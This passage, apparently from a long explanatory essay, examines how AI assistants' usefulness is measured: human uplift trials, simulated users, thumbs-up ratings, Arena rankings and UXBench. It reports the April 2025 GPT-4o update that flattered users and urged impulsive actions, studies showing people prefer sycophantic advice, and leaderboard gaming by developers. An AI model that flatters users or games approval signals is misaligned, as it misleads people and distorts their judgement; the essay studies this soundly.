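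Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few successes are weak evidence either way. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter as many completions with models as without to 2.6 times as many. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of around 19% and 40% when they decided how many people to recruit, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected.

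Other results suggest that models may help modestly. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the tasks on average. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Even the top of that range is below the gain in the written tests.

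The trial has no score for the models working alone, because a chatbot cannot do bench work. It therefore cannot show how much of the models' knowledge failed to reach the participants and how much was no use to novices. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

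### Programming tasks that neither can do alone

In ChatBench and in most of the biology tests, the model working alone often got the best result. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) looked for programming tasks on which a person would make a difference. They hid simple problems inside vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and business rules, and added enough tedious work to make solving them by hand slow. 45 students and recent graduates, all regular users of programming agents, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

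| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 17 of 90 (18.9%) |
| Model alone | 3 of 450 (0.7%) |
| Model alone, with a researcher fixing procedural hitches | 13 of 450 (2.9%) |
| Person with model | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |

Here the person with the model did better than either alone, and a gain this large over the person alone would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). The gain was largest on the hardest tasks, where the number solved rose from two to seven out of 30. In a survey afterwards, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, so the AI did more than type out their plans.

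The model alone scored near zero because Luo and colleagues kept a problem only if their baseline model solved at most 5% of its variants and other leading models at most 10%. The study therefore shows that tasks exist on which people and models need each other, but not how common such tasks are. The researchers also acknowledge that the finding could become outdated if a better model solves the same tasks alone. They tested models available in July 2025 and left out some of the strongest, such as o3, because Copilot did not support them.

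In an older experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues tested whether better models help programmers more with ordinary exercises. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. They randomly assigned each programmer to work alone or with one of seven models, ranging from a small version of Code Llama to GPT-4o. The models either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. As in ChatBench, the model did not see the task unless the programmer described it.

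Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, mainly by reducing the time they needed per task. But a large gap between two models' benchmark scores did not bring an equally large gap in productivity. The ChatBench results are consistent with this. People with GPT-4o outscored people with Llama in every subject in the table above, so the benchmark ranked the two models correctly, even though it overstated the gap between them and poorly predicted results on individual questions.

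Programmers' preferences were a worse guide to their performance than benchmarks were. Mozannar and colleagues recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, both of which a company can collect from its own product at almost no cost. These records matched how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not how well they performed. Someone can quickly accept a plausible line of code and then spend much longer finding out what is wrong with it.

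### Why some people get more from the same model

Two clerks who are equally good at settling claims by hand may get quite different results with the same assistant. This is hard to see in raw scores, because one clerk may have had easier claims. Exam designers have the same problem when students answer different questions, and they solve it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and the questions' difficulty together.

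Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended this method to people working with AI. A simplified version gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. With d for the difficulty of the question and m for the contribution of the model,

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − d

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ + m − d

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success, and log-odds of 2 mean 88%. Two clerks with a θ of 0 each have a 50% chance on a claim with a d of 0 when they work alone. With an assistant whose m is 1, the first clerk's chance stays at 50% if her κ is −1, while the second clerk's rises to 88% if his κ is 1.

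Riedl and Weidmann found that people's κ differs from their θ, using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with the same two models as in ChatBench. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that allowing for two abilities rather than one improved predictions of people's answers by about five times as much as chance typically would.

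Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people gained 29 percentage points over working alone when they used GPT-4o, and 23 when they used Llama. People who were weaker alone gained the most, but those who were stronger alone still did best overall. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain "synergy", though beating the person alone is a lower standard than beating both the person and the model.

They also found that people who were better at working out what someone else knows or believes, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but no better alone. This fits the transcripts in ChatBench, where people often left out information that the model needed. For someone with none of this ability, the estimated benefit of AI was close to zero, though the interval around that estimate is wide. Researchers can't assign theory of mind at random, so a related trait, such as patience in writing,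 could be the real cause.

### Do experienced users succeed more often?

If working with AI is a separate skill, people might improve with practice. In its *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) compared one week of February conversations from people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with those from newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about three points when Anthropic compared only people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a company, and about four when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

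Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the measure may miss errors that neither Claude nor the user noticed. Early users may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got little out of Claude may have left, the same selection effect that inflates satisfaction scores. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 60%. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the average among those who remain is 63%, although nobody has learned anything. That increase is about the size of the difference Anthropic found. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and following the same people from their first week would show whether they improve with experience.

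In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how skilled users behave. They had language models label about 27,000 conversations between anonymous users and ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025, then removed two large batches of unusual conversations. The labels covered the user's skill, the complexity of the task, and any sign that the conversation had gone wrong.

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
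|---|---|---|
| Average complexity of the task (1–5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with at least one sign of failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |

An invisible failure is one where the conversation seems to end well but the answer misses what the user needed. Skilled users had more failures, partly because they tried harder tasks. But about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations failed invisibly, compared with 14% of the most skilled users' (the product of the last two rows). Users who don't notice a failure have no reason to give a bad rating, so the least skilled users might well report a smoother experience.

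Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. The models labelled users as skilled largely for questioning answers and asking for changes, and a user's objection also makes a failure visible. Both labels came from the same transcripts. A better test would measure skill in one set of conversations and success in another, preferably on tasks with known answers.

Other evidence suggests that practice alone may not be enough. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had people solve one puzzle based on Connect Four with an AI assistant, then another without it. People who used generative AI more than a few times a week were more likely to struggle with the second puzzle.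 The paper treats this finding as exploratory, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways. The second puzzle also tested how well people do without the assistant, which is a different skill from getting good answers out of it. Those who struggled and those who succeeded had rated the assistant about equally easy to use, at 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 respectively.

Practice may help more when people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the large review from 2024. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies that told participants the correct outcome. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback and worse results when they didn't, perhaps because people find it hard to discount a convincing explanation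 until they have seen a few turn out to be wrong. The studies also differed in other ways, which may account for some of these results. Most users of AI assistants get little such feedback. For example, a clerk may never hear that a customer successfully appealed against a settlement she wrote with an assistant's help.

### Simulated users

Studies with people cost too much to repeat for every new model, so Kulveit and colleagues want models that imitate users to do part of the testing. ChatBench makes it possible to test this idea because each simulated conversation can be compared with real ones. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and told it to play a person asking another AI for help answering it. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested both versions on the other 159.

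| Way of predicting how often real people get a question right | Correlation, people with GPT-4o | Average error | Correlation, people with Llama | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-alone score | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Training raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. The untrained simulator stated the problem clearly and left little out, so it produced perfect scores far more often than real people did. The trained version made more of the mistakes people make, and its opening messages looked more like theirs.

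An untrained simulator was no better overall than using no simulated user, since the model-alone score correlated more strongly with the real results. Training made simulation worthwhile, but for Llama the trained simulator's correlation was only 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the model-alone score. An average error of 15 points per question is also larger than the real difference between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama. Errors on single questions may partly cancel out over a whole test, so the simulator could still rank two models correctly, but only if it isn't biased in favour of one of them.

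The simulator learned from people answering multiple-choice questions in five subjects with two models from 2024. A newer model might ask what the user has left out, and the training data would contain few examples of how people respond to that. The simulator also imitates participants as a group, so it can estimate how often people get a question right but not which of them will fail. Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that people differ a good deal in how likely they are to fail.

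Some benchmarks let the tester control the human's role. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much authority the human participant had, how they could step in, and what persona they followed, in tasks such as rebooking a flight. Treating the human as an equal partner raised scores by up to 36.7 points compared with an agent working alone. Giving the human still more control brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. In one example, an agent working alone kept the passenger in business class, although a single question would have revealed that the passenger wanted the cheapest economy seats.

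A gain of that size depends on a participant who knows what they want and replies when asked. Real customers may change their minds or approve a booking without reading it, and over several weeks they may come to trust the assistant too much or too little.

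## What happens when users' approval becomes the target?

Studies that use recruited participants and questions with known answers are slow, so companies that update their assistants every few weeks also collect opinions inside the product. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or pick the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Companies use these opinions to compare and train models. A model trained to win approval may learn to do so in ways that don't make it more useful.

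### What a thumbs-up records

The usual summary of these clicks is the positivity rate, which is thumbs-up divided by all thumbs. It depends heavily on who chooses to click. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on the dislike button but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts for the claims clerks, 800 good and 200 bad. If the clerks click thumbs-up on 1% of the good drafts and thumbs-down on 4% of the bad ones, there are eight clicks of each kind, so the positivity rate is 50% even though 80% of the drafts are good.

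Users also rate an answer soon after reading it. A clerk may give a settlement letter a thumbs-up because it reads well, and learn two months later, or never, that the amount was wrong. A thumbs-up therefore records a user's first impression, which doesn't show whether the answer was right or whether the user finished the task.

### Turning votes into a rating

The best-known source of head-to-head votes is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena reports more than 82 million votes.

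Ranking models by their share of wins would penalise those that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the scale commonly used for such ratings,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B. Its odds of winning are 64/36, or 1.78, so its rating lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or about 100 points. If B also leads model C by 100 points, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their votes, even if no voter has compared the two. In practice, software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. A rating of 1,200 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings.

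Because visitors compare two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, brands and rising expectations distort votes less than they distort satisfaction surveys. But a vote for the less wrong of two wrong answers counts as much as any other. Visitors may not know the correct answer, and their votes don't record what happened if they used the answer they chose.

Presentation can also influence votes. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the leaderboard, introduced a ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and for their headings, bold text and lists. In outline, the adjustment adds a term for style:

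log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here β is a model's strength and γ is how much voters favour a feature such as length. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, that advantage is counted in γ rather than in the wordy model's β. The adjustment can't separate padding from useful detail, though, and it doesn't cover a confident tone or flattery.

Surge AI, a company that sells human judgements of AI output, checked 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if each vote had been decided by a coin toss. The result is striking if the 500 votes were typical, but the company has a commercial interest in it, and its staff's opinions don't measure whether the answers helped anyone.

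### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too much, a habit researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

In part of the training, the model produces answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

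Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the two signals score a candid answer and a flattering one.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer until users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for a third of the total signal. Beyond that point, it favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

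OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its launch checks did not include a test for it. The company chose to trust the users' positive signals over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

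The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because so many people now ask ChatGPT for personal advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

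The episode shows that a model can pass a test of user approval and still be unfit for release. It doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone caused the problem, because OpenAI has not published figures that separate the effect of that data from that of the other changes. In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

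### Do people rate flattering answers as better?

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery because researchers control what the model says. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. A later version in the journal *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

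In the first experiment, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum. Forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants were randomly assigned to read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. The added experiment repeated this but told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The model had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

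The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were, on seven-point scales, among people who received the supportive version.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
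| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and all the differences in the table are statistically significant. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one. Some people described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised it was flattering them.

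Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval and included no neutral condition, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as support. The lack of a neutral condition matters most in the live chat, where the critical model was instructed to find fault whatever the participant had done. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and would then have had good reason to rate the model poorly. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer a worse answer, because the forum's verdict provides at least a rough standard for good advice.

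All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments measured their intentions on the day of the experiment. The results don't show whether people would still prefer the flattering model if a friend later stopped speaking to them.

### Ratings of conversations that may weaken judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real use of Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors at outside institutions. They defined three ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's own judgement:

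- It could distort the person's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- It could make moral judgements for them, such as declaring a partner "toxic".
- It could take over personal decisions, such as by writing every message in a romance word for word.

A language model classified 1.5 million conversations by their potential for each kind of harm. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

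Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than the average for all rated conversations. This held for each of the three kinds and was consistent across subjects, so the difference isn't only because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

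The results differed when the transcripts suggested that harm had actually occurred. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. People who had acted on the assistant's words or judgements against their own values gave ratings well below average. Their transcripts often contained regret, such as from someone who had sent a message the assistant wrote and then felt it "wasn't me". Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem to reflect harm only if the user notices it before rating.

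This study cannot show that weakened judgement caused the higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer, and people who give a thumbs up or down differ from those who don't. The classifier also makes mistakes. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are stronger evidence of cause because they used random assignment. Their results and this study's data from real users support each other.

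Training on preferences doesn't have to make the problem worse. Companies often train a preference model to predict which answer people would choose, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best from larger and larger groups. If the model had favoured harmful answers, their share among the winners would have grown. The share hardly changed, so using this model was less harmful than users' raw thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it didn't make harmful answers rarer either.

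### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Developers compete for high places on public leaderboards, so they have reason to optimise for users' votes directly. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard's operators later stated that Meta should have made clear it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators added the publicly available version separately. According to Surge AI, the customised model answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not give the time.

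Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit covering two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main finding was that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

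If a developer tests many versions of a model and picks the highest score, that score will tend to be inflated, even if the versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of one model and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,059 and 1,097.

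LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, since a 17-point lead means winning just 52.4% of votes. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher score is selecting an error in its own favor.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

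LMArena's argument holds for a lead that came from luck, because new votes replace the lucky ones, but not for a lead that came from voters liking one version more. If one of the 27 versions is chattier and voters like that, it will keep its lead however many votes arrive. The Decoder reports that LMArena's operators consider it positive if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people. Whether they are right depends on whether the preferred version also helps people more, which votes don't measure.

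Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training for the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and has a language model judge the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how human voters would have responded, but it suggests that a model can get much better at one style of test without getting much better in general.

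Some of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena complained that the paper put open models' share of the leaderboard's data at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. In the paper, 8.9% is the share for fully open-source models, and another 29.7% went to models whose weights are public but whose training is not. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's operators did not address developers picking their best score in their first replies. Arena has since changed some rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a rating based on votes from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. But developers can still test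 several versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, perhaps to three. The new rules make luck and switching models less rewarding, but developers can still search for whatever voters like.

Arena has also begun to rank models without new votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, its AutoEvals have since July 2026 used reward models, which learn from millions of past votes to predict people's preferences. These models are faster than voters but can reproduce the voters' tastes. Arena's rankings of agents also include records of behaviour, such as how often a model's commands to the computer fail, according to the *Leaderboard Changelog*. The failure rate measures part of the agent's work directly, but an agent can run every command without error and still build the wrong thing.

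### HUMAINE: a better sample of voters

People who visit a leaderboard for fun may want different things from an assistant than other people. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B among people under 35, and 45% among older people. If 80% of voters are under 35, A wins 57% of the vote overall. In the whole adult population, the share under 35 might be only 30%. With that mix of voters, A would win 49.5% and B would lead.

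Prolific, which recruits participants for many of the studies described earlier, tries to correct this selection effect with its own leaderboard, *HUMAINE*. The company recruits people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain to compare models side by side. They judge several qualities, such as reasoning, trust and communication style, instead of only picking a winner.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the pilot study in which Prolific developed the list of qualities. Prolific recruited 514 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, choosing a product or following up on a job application, with a different model for each. They exchanged at least four messages with each model, then rated the experience on about 30 scales, including usefulness.

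This is better evidence of what the public thinks than a count of volunteers' votes. Separate scores can also show that a model scores higher than another on style but lower on trust, which a single vote can't show. People also have more to judge after several messages than after a single answer.

HUMAINE uses a better sample and records people's impressions in more detail, but its scores still measure reported usefulness. Someone who rates a model's help with a job application hasn't yet heard from the employer, and can't tell from the conversation alone whether the model deserved their trust. A person who likes one quality of a model may also score it higher on all the others. If flattery appeals to people of every age and political affiliation, a representative sample will measure that appeal more accurately but won't remove it from the scores. To measure benefit, Prolific would have to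 check whether the meal plans met the dietary restrictions, or find out which applicants got a reply.

### UXBench: tests built from complaints

UXBench, which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University released in June 2026, is based on what annoyed real users. Its 7,400 test cases come from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a Chinese assistant, whose users had agreed to share their data.

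Few people click the dislike button, so Hong, Zeng and colleagues also looked for signs of dissatisfaction in users' behaviour, including repeated or rephrased questions, complaints and skimming. They count an answer as skimmed if the user writes again within 30 seconds and has spent less than 0.15 seconds per character, or about 22 seconds for a 150-character answer. A fast reader with a quick follow-up question could also meet these criteria, so a language model checks the flagged cases.

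The benchmark has three parts:

1. A model reads 2,000 conversations and predicts whether the user reacted well or badly.
2. A model writes a new answer to each of 4,900 requests where the original answer had drawn negative feedback.
3. A model replies to each of 500 users who have just complained.

Models were poor at noticing dissatisfaction. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the 26 existing models tested, with 75.3% correct, but it recognised 89.1% of the good reactions and only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the bad ones. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 17,000 other conversations that users had liked or disliked. It was right 77.2% of the time and recognised 72.4% of the bad reactions.

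That reward model, not a user, scores the new answers in the other two parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the second part, with 57.1% of its answers rated good, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the third, with only 12.8%. Newer models tended to score higher on the second part, but the correlation with release date was moderate (0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85).

The percentages are hard to take literally. In the first part, the reward model classified 27.6% of bad reactions as good. If it made errors at the same rate on new answers, even an assistant that satisfied nobody would score about 28%. GPT-5 mini scored 24% on the second part, and every model scored far below 28% on the third, so the error rate must be different on new answers. Nobody knows how accurate the reward model is on those answers, because the original users never saw them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues asked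 five experts to compare pairs of answers, and the experts preferred the one the reward model had rated good in 83.3% of cases. But this check used only 30 requests, and only pairs that the reward model had scored clearly differently.

The reward model could also favour sycophancy, since it learned from likes and dislikes. When the researchers compared answers that received opposite verdicts, the opening sentence often seemed to matter. "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" did better than a more formal apology. That is a reasonable way to admit a mistake, but a model could learn to say it to users who are wrong, and UXBench doesn't test for this.

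UXBench comes closer to measuring usefulness than a thumbs-up count does, because it uses a broader set of signals than clicks alone, including repeated questions. Someone who has to ask again probably didn't get what they needed. The most common fault in the bad cases was wordiness, which wastes readers' time and which few benchmarks penalise. But the benchmark predicts whether people will be satisfied, so a user who leaves happy with a wrong answer still counts as a success. To find out whether the new answers are more useful, Tencent would have to give them to a random half of its users and compare how many people in each half solved their problem.

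## Can user reports show how capable a model is?

Even a perfect measure of how much an assistant helps people would not measure what the model can do. People still infer capability from usefulness, as Dean Valentine did when new models stopped improving ZeroPath's scanner. User reports can support some conclusions about a model's capability, but reported successes and failures differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence.

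### Successes and failures as evidence

Suppose a claims clerk who reads no Portuguese has to settle a claim that depends on a Portuguese contract. She uses only her AI assistant, and a translator later confirms that she understood the contract correctly. The model must have been able to read it. This conclusion holds only if the clerk's understanding was correct, she could not have reached it alone, and the help came from the model rather than a colleague.

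Users' own accounts often fall short of this standard. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes several early claims by staff that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

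It is also hard to judge whether someone could have done a task without a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise from a later Anthropic card in which participants worked on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may have been right, but no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Helping people finish a task they couldn't have finished alone is weak evidence of a model's capability if the result wouldn't work.

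A single success also doesn't show how reliable the model is. In one example in the Mythos Preview card, the model had finished speeding up a piece of software but then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. Runs typically took about 7.58 microseconds, and when one happened to take 7.473, the model recorded it as a new best. Users can collectively make the same mistake of reading too much into a lucky result. If a model solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts and 10,000 people try once each, about ten of them can truthfully report a success.

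Failures are harder to interpret. The same card describes a session in which an employee asked whether Anthropic's interface for developers accepts two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. When the employee asked it to run a test, it sent two messages and immediately got the right answer. The model was able to find the answer but didn't run the test until told to. Its first answers still wasted the employee's time, so a poor rating would have been fair as a judgement of usefulness.

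A model can also fail because the user left out a necessary detail, as ChatBench's participants often did, or because the product gave it too little time or the wrong documents. One person's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, but many failures can be stronger evidence. Suppose that each serious attempt to use an ability would have a 1% chance of leading to a reported success if the model had that ability. The chance of no reported successes in 300 attempts would then be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if all 300 people leave out the same instruction.

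### Why a much better model can seem the same

Most user requests are not very hard. Once a model handles nearly all of them, a better one has little room to improve users' experience. This is called a ceiling effect. Suppose one model handles 95% of everyday requests and another handles 98%. A clerk who makes 20 requests a week will see about one failure a week with the first model and two every five weeks with the second. If she checked every answer, she would need about 300 requests, or 15 weeks of work, with each model to bring the margin of error down to three points, the size of the difference itself.

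The two models could still be very far apart on hard problems. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

Ordinary users might see little of such a gain. In log-odds, the scale used in item response theory, going from 5% to 97.6% is an increase of about 6.6. Suppose the older model handles 95% of everyday requests, and 2% fail with any model because the user has left something out. On the remaining 98%, the older model succeeds about 97% of the time, a log-odds of 3.5. Adding 6.6 raises that rate to over 99.99%, which lifts overall success on everyday requests from 95% to about 98%.

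| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 problems | 5% | 97.6% |
| Everyday requests, including the 2% that always fail | 95% | 98% |

In this calculation, a gain of more than 90 points on the benchmark becomes a gain of three points for users. The calculation treats skill at mathematics and skill at everyday requests as a single ability. But companies train models heavily on mathematics, so everyday ability may have risen much less. Users' ratings would look about the same whether everyday ability rose as much as mathematical ability or much less, so they can't show which happened.

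Over roughly this period, developers' opinion of AI tools hardly changed in Stack Overflow's surveys, and MeasuringU's recommendation scores fell. The ceiling effect could explain why opinion hardly changed, but not why the scores fell.

People also ask more of a better model. If the clerk starts handing over whole claim files, and these make up 30% of her requests, she might get a good result on 80% of them and on 98% of the rest. Her overall success rate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 98%, or about 93%, which is lower than the 95% she had with the older model, even though the new one does much more of her work.

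Users with very hard problems are better able to notice progress. Researchers at AI companies have such problems, and they can often use a model before anyone outside the company.

### AI companies asking their own staff

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to judge whether a model could automate AI research. The worry is that AI could speed up the development of better AI, creating a feedback loop. Under the version that applied to Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

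Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule this out, since a model that failed them presumably couldn't do the job. By early 2026 its models were passing nearly all the tasks, so for Claude Opus 4.6 the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The results below come from its system cards and a separate internal study from 2025.

| Model or study | Who answered | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Reported productivity with AI |
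|---|---|---|---|
| Internal study, 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | not a main question | 1.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 researchers | None said yes | About 2x, according to one of them |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | see the card | Median 2x, average over 3x |
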